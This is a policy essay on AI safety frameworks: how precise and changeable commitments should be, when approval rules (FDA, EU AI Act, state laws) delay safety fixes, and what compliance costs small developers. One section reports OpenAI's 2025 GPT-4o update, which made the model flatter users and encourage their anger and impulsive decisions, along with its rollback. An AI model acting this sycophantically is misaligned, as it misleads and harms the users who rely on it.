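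The first developer could also protect itself by promising 50 hours of testing. That number is precise and easy to check, but managers could later halve the testing to save time without breaking the commitment.

A published finding that a leading AI company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more with customers, investors and courts than a fine would. Fines in Illinois are small for such a company, so they may not be the main reason to promise less. There is no clear evidence yet that liability has made frameworks vaguer, although Anthropic's decision to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework is consistent with that theory. Some developers may make precise promises anyway, because customers and prospective employees value them.

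Detailed commitments let auditors catch a company that breaks them, so companies have an incentive to stay vague. A regulator could weaken that incentive by requiring every framework to state who will test a model and for how long, so that vague developers no longer have an advantage. But the regulator would have to decide which details matter, and developers might keep concentrating on those after better measures became available. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

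### When rules should be hard to change

Some safety procedures are deliberately made hard to change. A company usually writes safety commitments when it has time to think, and is most tempted to drop them when a competitor is about to release a better model. A commitment that managers can drop at that point gives little protection. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) objects that developers can revise their frameworks at will, and that OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that voluntary commitments are only a start and that safety needs enforceable standards and independent oversight.

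Esso's switch to less frequent risk assessments at Longford postponed the plant's next one until after the explosion, which shows what can happen when a procedure is too easy to relax. Anthropic also decided to test its models less often, but it wanted to make room for more thorough tests. An outsider who saw only the two amendments could not tell which one was sensible.

Keeping a useless password rule annoys people and may weaken some passwords, but wrongly removing a safeguard against the theft of a dangerous AI model could do far more harm. So it also makes sense for safeguards to be somewhat harder to remove than to add, especially if they take little effort to keep. The argument is weaker for a test that occupies the company's best researchers, because they could be looking for dangers that the test misses.

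### Ways to keep rules up to date

Giving a required test an expiry date makes it easier to drop. If the test lapses after a year unless someone renews it, its supporters have to explain why it is still useful, and nobody has to take the blame for abolishing it. This suits tests that quickly become outdated as AI models improve. It is dangerous for protections that should last, such as controls on who can copy a model's weights, because a company might let them lapse by accident or on purpose. Renewal can also become a formality.

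Another option is to fix the goal and let the method change. The BSI's main text requires passwords to be hard to guess but not too complex to use, while separate guidance suggests particular lengths and combinations of characters. An AI framework could commit a company to finding out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and leave the choice of test to a technical document that staff update often. But a goal is harder to audit than a method. An auditor who lacks the expertise to judge a new test may go back to asking for the familiar one, and a company could replace a hard test with an easy one while claiming to pursue the same goal.

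Recording the reason for each rule helps with both problems. NIST now forbids organisations to demand particular mixtures of letters, digits and symbols in passwords, and explains why in an appendix. A reason is most useful when someone can test it. Zhang and colleagues could check the claim that regular password changes lock out a thief who has the old password, whereas a vague claim like "regular changes improve security" is much harder to refute. If the recorded reason for the biology test had been that it separates dangerous models from harmless ones, the first year in which every model scored above 95% would have shown that it no longer did. The people who later took over the test could have cited that reason when proposing a replacement, and an auditor without a biology degree could have understood it.

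A written reason works best with a review date, which prompts someone to reread it. For an important test, the company could also run the old and new versions side by side on one or two models before dropping the old one. If the old version finds a danger that the new one misses, the company should keep the old one longer.

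## When do approval rules delay safety fixes?

A change-approval rule requires someone to review and accept a modification before anyone uses it. This stops some harmful changes but also delays some good ones, so an organisation may have to wait for permission to fix a danger it already knows how to fix. American makers of medical software typically wait about five months when a change needs clearance. Most security patches do not need clearance, although the regulator has repeatedly had to correct the belief that they do. There is no public record of a change-approval rule delaying a safety fix at a frontier AI developer, and the new AI laws contain very few provisions that could cause such a delay.

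### Which changes to medical software need clearance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software that reads scans or controls a pump. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and cannot sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

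Under FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a change probably needs no new 510(k) if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only restores the device to the specification the FDA last cleared. Any other change probably needs one if it creates a serious new risk, adds or alters a safeguard needed to prevent serious harm, or could significantly affect how well the device does its medical job. If none of these applies, the manufacturer keeps a written record of its reasoning.

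A change can count as having a significant effect because it makes a device safer. The FDA expects a new submission when a manufacturer changes a device to reduce a known risk or in response to injuries, even if the new version passes all its tests. Safety fixes are therefore among the changes most likely to need clearance.

Suppose a drug pump lets a nurse enter ten times the intended dose without a warning. If the cleared specification included a warning but a bug stopped it from appearing, the manufacturer can fix the bug and release the new version. If nobody had thought of a warning, adding one probably requires a 510(k), although the danger to patients is the same. The distinction makes some sense because the FDA has already reviewed a pump with the first warning but not one with the second, and a badly designed warning might go off so often that nurses learn to ignore it.

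The rules also limit some delays. If a manufacturer makes five changes and only one needs clearance, it can release the other four immediately if they work independently. It can also strengthen an already adequate safeguard without waiting for clearance. But it must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, so it cannot avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones.

### How long clearance takes

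*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 151 days for 510(k) clearance of machine-learning devices in 2024. Devices with no equivalent on the market go through a different process, which took a median of 372 days. The average for all 510(k)s was about 156 days in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the investment bank BTIG that MedTech Dive reported. The FDA's draft goals for 2028 to 2032 would lower the average from 128 days to 112.

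The FDA is responsible for only part of the wait. Its *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) separates the days a submission spends with reviewers from the days the company spends answering their questions. In the office for neurological devices, submissions from the 2025 fiscal year took an average of 142 days, 77 with the FDA and 65 with the companies. A better-prepared company could have shortened the wait considerably.

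These averages mix new products with changes to existing ones, so they do not show how long an urgent repair takes. The FDA's *How To Prepare A Special 510(k)* describes a shorter review for some changes to a manufacturer's own device, which the agency aims to finish in 30 days. It is open mainly to changes that companies can test with well-established methods. Almarie and colleagues found 159 machine-learning devices that went through the 510(k) process in 2024, of which 20 used this route.

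### The patches that never needed permission

Manufacturers can always update medical devices for cybersecurity, and the FDA usually doesn't need to review changes made only to improve security, according to an agency fact sheet. It lists the belief that manufacturers can't make these updates as a myth. FDA officials also rebutted the claim that every security update needs "re-certification", MedTech Intelligence reported. Indiana University warns its staff not to assume that patching these systems means onerous FDA paperwork.

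None of these sources shows how many people believed the myth or how many patches it delayed. But the belief could easily last, because it gives people an excuse for leaving a scanner unpatched, and they would have no such excuse if they patched it and broke it. A hospital technician can point to a federal regulator, and so can a manufacturer that does not want to pay for testing.

The fact sheet's short answer is also too simple. The exemption covers only patches that affect nothing else, and the manufacturer has to test for other effects. If a new encryption routine slows a heart monitor's display, the company must go back through the other questions that determine whether the change needs approval. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise asking the FDA first, and the fix would then wait for an approval that the law may not require.

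### Approving a change before anyone makes it

AI devices make the problem worse because their makers want to retrain them as new data arrives. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company asks for permission to make future changes when it first submits the device. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

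1. The company describes the specific changes it intends to make.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how its tests will control the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the company can later make the listed changes by the agreed method without another submission. A company that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize it.

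The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), illustrates the limits with an imaginary monitor for intensive care. Its AI sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the plan lets the company retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The company retrains it, meets the target and releases the new version. In another scenario, the retrained AI can also predict emergencies before they begin. The company cannot advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan included no way to test predictions.

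Fibresolve is an AI that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans. Its first version used only the scan, while the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. The second version identified 44.6% of those with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. The difference was three more correct diagnoses and three fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. The update still passed, because the plan required only evidence that the new version was not more than ten percentage points worse.

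Most of the researchers worked for the company that makes Fibresolve. They tested the update on the patients from the original study, which makes the method fast because nobody has to run another clinical study. However, a company that tested many updates on the same 300 people could choose a version that happened to work best on them.

Only 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a predetermined change control plan, according to Almarie and colleagues, though the agency didn't finish its guidance on these plans until that December. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) issued an order classifying a type of imaging software whose official name includes "with predetermined change control plan".

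A more basic limit is that the plans cover only changes a company can foresee, as *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European rules, points out. That works for routine retraining, but the most urgent safety fixes are often for flaws that nobody expected.

### When the flawed version has the certificate

Approval rules can delay security fixes to encryption software. American federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must generally use modules (self-contained pieces of encryption software or hardware) that have passed a government validation programme. Each certificate covers particular versions, so when a vendor repairs a flaw in a validated module, the repaired version may have no certificate until it is validated too, while the flawed version keeps its own. Until then, an agency may have to choose between staying compliant and installing the fix.

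Strict rules for encryption make sense because a small mistake in the code can make secret keys easy to guess while everything appears to work normally, so users may not notice for years. But the certificate shows only that the module passed its tests at the time. Once someone has published a way to attack the module, the certificate is much weaker evidence of security than the patch, yet an auditor who checks only for certificates would still prefer the unpatched version.

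### Does outside approval prevent failures?

Software companies often require a manager or a committee outside the team to approve each change. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim used several years of surveys of software workers to examine whether this helps. Teams that needed outside approval released changes less often, took longer to get each one into use and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes were no less likely to fail. Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommended that teammates review each other's changes, with automated tests to catch faults.

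The survey data cannot show that approval committees are useless. Respondents were not a random sample, and they described their own teams' performance. Companies may also impose committees on their most fragile systems. Those systems would otherwise fail more often, so an equal failure rate could mean that the committees work. The data also cover ordinary failures, such as website outages, and a committee might still be worth having if it prevented one disaster in ten years.

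Changes made quickly can do a lot of damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers an update meant to help its software recognise new kinds of attack. A fault in the update crashed millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

CrowdStrike did check the update before releasing it, but a bug in its automated checker let the faulty file pass. The company then sent the update to everyone at once. A trial on a small group of computers would have revealed the fault within minutes. A committee that took two weeks to review each update might also have caught it, but each review would have delayed customers' protection against new attacks by two weeks.

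### When a review is worth the wait

A simple calculation shows what matters. Let q be the chance that a review stops a harmful change, and H the harm that the change would have done. Let d be the number of days the review takes, and h the harm that the unfixed flaw does each day. The review is worth having if

q·H > d·h

Suppose the review has a 2% chance of stopping a change that would have done 1,000 units of harm, and the unfixed flaw does one unit of harm a day. The review then prevents 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units of harm on average, so it does more good than harm only if it takes less than 20 days. A five-day delay causes five units of harm, while a 30-day delay causes 30.

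A longer review may also be more thorough. The extra 25 days would be worth it only if they raised the chance of stopping a harmful change from 2% to more than 4.5%.

The break-even point depends on how much harm the flaw does each day. If attackers are already exploiting it and it does 50 units a day, the break-even point falls from 20 days to less than ten hours. A single deadline for every kind of change will therefore be too long for some and too short for others.

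CrowdStrike's mistake suggests a third option, which is to release the change to 1% of users, wait a day, and then release it to everyone else. If the trial reveals every harmful change that the review would have stopped, it prevents 99% of the harm from those changes and delays the fix by one day for 99% of users.

| | Harm prevented | Harm from delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 20 | 30 | −10 |
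| 5-day review | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 1-day trial on 1% of users | 19.8 | 1.0 | 18.8 |

The trial does best here because it limits the damage from a bad change without delaying a good one for long. But it works only if the harm appears quickly and stays with the users in the trial, as it does when a change crashes computers. If an AI model gave one person in a million usable instructions for a weapon, a day's trial would probably miss it, and the harm could reach people who never used the model. For a danger like that, H is so large that even a long review with a small chance of success could be worthwhile.

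Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and a company in a hurry will tend to guess a low q. The rule also leaves out the possibility that engineers who expect a review will test more carefully, which would prevent some harmful changes from reaching the reviewers at all.

### What counts as a substantial change to an AI model

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified." The developer may publish the report and release the model at the same time, and no official has to approve either. In the rule above, d is therefore the time it takes to write the report. New York's law follows the same pattern, and Illinois adds a yearly audit, which takes place after release.

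Many fixes probably do not produce a modified model. A developer that discovers a new jailbreak can add a filter or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Neither changes the model's weights, so on a natural reading the model is still the same. Retraining the model to refuse the dangerous request does change the weights, and a lawyer might be less sure whether a small amount of retraining is "substantial". At worst, a developer might choose a weaker filter over better retraining to avoid the question, but writing a report seems too small a burden to cause that often.

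The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, such as AI used in medicine or hiring. The assessment determines whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A new filter on a hiring tool could count if it changed which applicants the tool rejects. The Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, much as an FDA plan does.

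The Act does not require this assessment for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closer to a change-approval rule. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier case that the risks are acceptable, it should finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. A fix that only makes the model safer should not meet that condition. The developer does the assessment itself, so it does not have to wait for a regulator.

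A developer's own rules are more likely to delay a fix. Suppose its framework requires the head of safety to approve any change to the jailbreak filters, and an engineer finds a serious hole on a Saturday night when nobody can reach the head of safety. Closing the hole at once would violate the framework, and an Illinois auditor would have to report a material deviation. The developer could avoid this by writing an emergency procedure that lets the engineer act first and requires a review on Monday.

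### OpenAI's flattering model

By 25 April 2025 OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. Its standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Another month of the same tests would probably not have helped, because q was low for lack of such a test. Giving the testers' doubts more weight would have helped, and OpenAI said afterwards that it would let concerns of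 this kind block a release.

A small trial also failed to catch the problem here, although one would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty update. Crashing computers are an obvious sign of trouble, but people who enjoy flattery may give a higher rating to the model that flatters them.

The case supports different rules for releasing a change and reversing one. If OpenAI had needed a 30-day review to restore the old model, hundreds of millions of people would have spent another month with the sycophantic one. The public had already used the old version for about four weeks, so a review was less likely to find anything new in it than in an untried update. The FDA's exemption for restoring a device to its cleared specification rests on the same reasoning. Reversing an update can still do harm if the update also fixed a security flaw, so someone should check what else the reversal would undo.

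### Has an approval rule delayed an AI safety fix?

There is no publicly documented case of an approval rule delaying a safety fix at a frontier AI developer. OpenAI needed no outside permission to withdraw its update, and would not have needed it under California's law or the EU's code. Claims that these laws already delay safety fixes describe what could happen under a stricter law.

The lack of cases is only moderately reassuring, because the laws are new and a company that waited a week for its lawyers to approve a filter would have little reason to announce the delay. Companies could settle the question by recording when they discovered each serious flaw, when a fix was ready and when they released it. A long gap between the last two dates would suggest that approval caused the delay, although engineers might have used the time for testing.

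The closest evidence that approval rules delay safety fixes comes from medical AI. In Europe, updating a medical AI can trigger a new conformity assessment, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and expense often lead manufacturers to sell a version that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients and hospital equipment change. The paper doesn't identify a patient whom an update would have saved, but it describes a worse problem than slow review, because the manufacturer never makes the improvement and regulators therefore have no late application to count.

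## Does compliance crowd out small developers and safety work?

Critics of AI safety rules often conflate two complaints: that compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and that compliance takes researchers away from safety work. Fixed costs do burden small companies more, but the American frontier laws spare them the expensive duties, so the first complaint applies mainly to the European Union's rules for high-risk products. The second rests largely on testimony, as does the reply that legal duties make safety teams bigger.

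### A fixed cost of $2 million

Suppose that proving compliance costs an AI developer $2 million a year, whatever its size.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% |

For the smallest company, 10% of revenue could be its whole profit, but the cost would be negligible for a leading developer. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $2 million in less than half an hour.

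The $2 million figure is invented, but it is about right for a serious audit. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded to promote audits of frontier AI, wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is roughly $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, five people working for six months would cost about $1.2 million. If the developer's own preparation cost the same amount again, as it did for companies under Sarbanes-Oxley, the total would be about $2.3 million.

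In practice, compliance costs rise somewhat with a developer's size, because a bigger developer has more models to examine and more staff to interview. This narrows the gap in cost as a share of revenue but doesn't close it. If the $10 billion company paid ten times as much as the small one, its bill would still be only 0.2% of revenue.

### Who the American laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

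| | Computing threshold (operations used in training) | Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year | None for universities |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year | Exempts universities doing academic research |
| Illinois | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year | Annual audit only above the revenue threshold |
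| EU, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ for the stricter duties | None | Separate rules for high-risk uses |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the university exemption, and DLA Piper (2025) compares the European and Californian computing thresholds.

The example company with $20 million in revenue would therefore be exempt from the safety framework, the risk summaries and the Illinois audit. If it had trained a frontier model, it would still have to publish a short report. California's list of required contents, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), consists of the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Most of that belongs on a product page anyway. The company would also have to report critical safety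 incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Few companies that small could train such a model. *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier draft of the California law, cites expert estimates that a training run at the threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If the run cost $80 million, $2 million of compliance would add 2.5%. For a start-up living on investors' money, it is more useful to compare compliance costs with training costs than with revenue, which may be close to zero.

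Companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A start-up that retrains a large open model is a harder case, because the computing used to train the original also went into the retrained model. But California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves, so a little retraining should not make a start-up a frontier developer there.

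A developer that passes $500 million in revenue takes on the full set of duties at once. At $2 million a year, these duties would cost 0.4% of that revenue, which is a weak reason to stop growing. The three laws are also similar, so a developer can reuse most of its compliance work. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for the Illinois law, apart from the audit.

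The current thresholds may be more likely to miss powerful models than to catch small companies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expected to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Small companies would be unaffected as long as the revenue test stayed.

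California's legislators wrote in the law that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, so the exemption for these companies is based on current models and could shrink.

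### Europe's high-risk rules

The complaint about small companies is stronger in Europe. The AI Act's stricter duties for general-purpose models have no revenue threshold, and its rules for high-risk systems depend on the system's purpose. Those high-risk rules cover a ten-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants, even if it has never trained a large model.

The law now gives smaller companies some relief. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). It extended several concessions to companies with fewer than 750 employees and €150 million in turnover, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, a trade group that had lobbied for the extension. These companies can submit simpler technical documents,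 which outside certifiers must accept, and can scale their quality management to their size. They also get priority in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. The Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), so there is little experience yet of what the high-risk rules cost, with or without the concessions.

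### What the EU study estimated, and what others made of it

The most quoted figures come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission. They identified the tasks the draft law would create, such as keeping records of training data, and estimated the cost of the time each would take. Their headline figure was a compliance cost of 17%. It applied only to high-risk systems, which they assumed were 10% of all AI systems (the Commission expected between 5% and 15%), and it applied in full only to a company that was doing none of the required work already.

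Then the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which also put the cost to a typical small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had probably multiplied the 17% by all AI investment, including the 90% that the study treated as outside the rules. Correcting for coverage alone reduces €31 billion to about €3.1 billion. The true figure would be lower still, because companies would do some of the required work anyway, such as testing whether the hiring software they sell works.

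CEPS had estimated that a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for keeping its products up to standard) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain. The €400,000 figure seems to be the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance, which comes to €401,400. A company that already has such a system would pay much less.

Commission staff left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have quality management, and said that including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller defended including it. The two sides were describing different companies. A maker of medical devices already has quality management, while a five-person start-up probably does not. So the average cost can be low even though a new company pays in full.

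Voss (2022), a paper from a member of the European Parliament, still used the larger figure after it had been corrected. It gave the set-up cost as "at least €400,000" and calculated that this would take 40% of the profits of a company with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin. With the CEPS figures, setting up the system would take 19% to 33% of one year's profit, and maintaining it would take about 7% a year. That is still a heavy cost for a company starting from nothing.

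Voss compared the Act with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, whose impact assessment had also failed to calculate what businesses would pay. The comparison suits the Act's high-risk rules, because the GDPR also covers companies of almost any size, but it is of little use for judging American laws that apply only above a revenue threshold of $500 million.

Other estimates vary just as much. For a California rule on risk assessments, the official estimate is 120 hours in the first year, while two chatbots playing compliance officers guessed 400 to 580, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. At $100 an hour, that is $12,000 to $58,000. AEI calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". Even an accurate total cost would not show whether small companies suffer disproportionately or customers end up paying, as the UK government's *Evidence to support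 the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes.

### Demands from customers and insurers

A company that no AI law covers may still have to prove to its customers that its product is safe. Suppose a 20-person company builds a note-taking tool for hospitals on top of a large developer's model. Each hospital sends its own questionnaire about testing, security and incidents. If the company fills out 30 questionnaires a year and each takes 20 hours, the work takes 600 hours, about a third of one employee's time.

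Insurers and investors could add to these demands. Fortune reported that Brundage expects they might push AI companies to hire independent auditors. The AI Underwriting Company is one of AVERI's funders. An insurer could reasonably ask less of a note-taking tool than of a frontier model, but it might find it cheaper to use one standard form for both.

A recognised audit could also help the small company. If all 30 hospitals accepted the same certificate, it would replace 30 questionnaires. The certificate would help an unknown company more than a famous one, which hospitals may trust without it.

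### Does compliance take time from safety research?

Compliance could displace safety work even at a company that can easily afford it, because spending more money does not quickly increase the number of people who know how to design a good test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* A better audit may therefore take more of the researchers' time than a review of documents would.

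Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers who each work 220 days a year. An audit requires two days of interviews with each of 20 researchers and 40 days of preparation from each of five senior ones. That takes 240 of the team's 22,000 working days, or about 1%. But the five senior researchers spend about 18% of their year on the audit, and they may be the ones who would have designed the next difficult test. A company could truthfully report that the audit took 1% of its safety team's time even if it displaced some of the team's best work.

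These numbers are invented, and the actual evidence is testimony. The clearest example is Anthropic's account of how frequent tests crowded out thorough ones, but a voluntary policy caused that problem, not an audit or a law.

### Who is available to do the checking

Outside evaluators are already short of time and access to models. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), some say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Good tests are also expensive. One evaluation company would need to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for details of each unpublished software flaw, so a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

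More trained people would not solve most of this. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to evaluators' reliance on voluntary access from developers, which means they have to "stay on their good side". A legal right of access could make existing evaluators more productive, but the Illinois right is for compliance audits and does not give evaluators more time with a model.

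But audits do need more people. Chiodo thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, because auditors can't assess work they don't understand. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the state's law would have delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Illinois gave the industry two years less.

Developers and evaluators hire at least partly from the same pool. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and that AI companies and safety officials describe the research community as small and close-knit. Brundage also came from a developer, OpenAI. These few moves don't show how many researchers developers are losing, or whether more people are moving the other way.

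A researcher who moves to an auditor still works on safety, and may do more good by finding a weak test at each of three developers than by improving the tests at one. Safety work loses more if the researcher spends the year confirming dates and signatures. Former employees may own shares in the company they left, so the Illinois ban on financial interests between auditor and developer could make qualified auditors harder to find.

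### Can a mandate make the safety team bigger?

A legal duty can protect a safety budget. When money is short, a head of safety who wants to keep five researchers has to argue against managers who would rather hire five product engineers. That argument is easier to win if an auditor will report on what the company decides. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects Illinois auditors to consider the safety staff's resources as well as their authority, and suggests that developers might formally appoint a chief AI safety officer.

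The evidence for this is also testimony. Holden Karnofsky credited Anthropic's old policy with a welcome growth in security staff, but the policy was voluntary and Anthropic was expanding anyway. A larger safety team also may not do more research. If a mandate creates work for ten people and the company hires six, the team grows but loses four people's worth of research time.

The effect depends on whom the company hires. Recruiting six researchers from a rival's safety team adds nothing to the total supply of safety researchers, but six people with experience in security audits or quality management could take over the records without reducing that supply, since they probably would not have been testing AI models otherwise. Audit firms can also save researchers' time. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms experienced in cybersecurity audits could develop the AI expertise they need by 2028.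 Such a firm could check the approvals and access logs itself and hire a few AI researchers to judge the tests.

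## Are complaints about compliance burden warnings or lobbying?

Many complaints are both. Technology companies and their investors, who would save money if legislators gave way, have made some of the loudest complaints about AI safety rules, but those complaints can still be true. Regulators have overestimated the cost of rules more often than they have underestimated it, although the rule that most resembles an AI audit cost far more than its regulator expected. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models, made some claims that were false and others that many safety researchers would accept.

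### Three kinds of objection

The economist Albert Hirschman sorted objections to reform into three types in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), and Naughton's *Reactionary rhetoric* quotes the definitions. Critics who argue perversity claim that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses. Those who argue futility claim that it will fail to "make a dent", and those who argue jeopardy claim that it will endanger something valuable that people already have.

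All three arguments appear in debates about AI. Critics warn that audits will take researchers away from safety work (perversity), that auditors will check signatures while dangerous models come from elsewhere (futility), and that rules will ruin start-ups or end America's lead (jeopardy). Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, used the last two in a letter to SB 1047's author, writing that the bill "will not achieve its intended goals" and would weaken the United States' position in technology.

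A critic can consistently argue both futility and jeopardy about the same rule, because a useless rule can still be expensive. A critic who argues both futility and perversity should explain which one they expect, because a law that changes nothing cannot also make developers less careful.

Identifying an argument's type does not refute it. The worry about box-ticking is a perversity argument, and Anthropic's experience with testing every three months suggests such arguments are sometimes right. According to Kris Yotam's wiki article *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman wanted people to assess the risks of both acting and not acting, and thought nobody could know either with certainty.

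### What earlier rules were expected to cost

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' cost forecasts with later measurements for 28 regulations. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of them and too low for three. An older study found that industry's forecasts overshot somewhat more, although its data were too broad to tie to particular rules.

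For rules from the EPA and OSHA, the US environmental and workplace-safety agencies, forecasts of the cost of removing each unit of pollution were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules achieved less than expected. After OSHA regulated coke ovens in 1976, for example, companies spent far less than forecast, mainly because many did not fully comply. AI audits could turn out cheap for the same reason. If auditors only check signatures, critics will seem to have exaggerated the cost, even though it was low because developers did little.

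Cost forecasts can be too high without anyone being dishonest. In their 1999 working paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington and colleagues explain that regulators get most of their data from the companies they regulate. A company that has not yet looked for a cheap way to comply may quote the price of equipment already on sale. Companies also complain when an estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high, so regulators mostly hear about underestimates.

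The classic false alarm about compliance burden concerned vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic. In 1974, after workers had died of a rare liver cancer, OSHA cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1. A chemical manufacturers' association had argued that any limit below 50 would mean "liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects failed predictions. The Office of Technology Assessment (1995), in *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*, found that the main industries complied fully within 18 months. They spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's consultant had forecast. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a process that both improved PVC production and reduced exposure.

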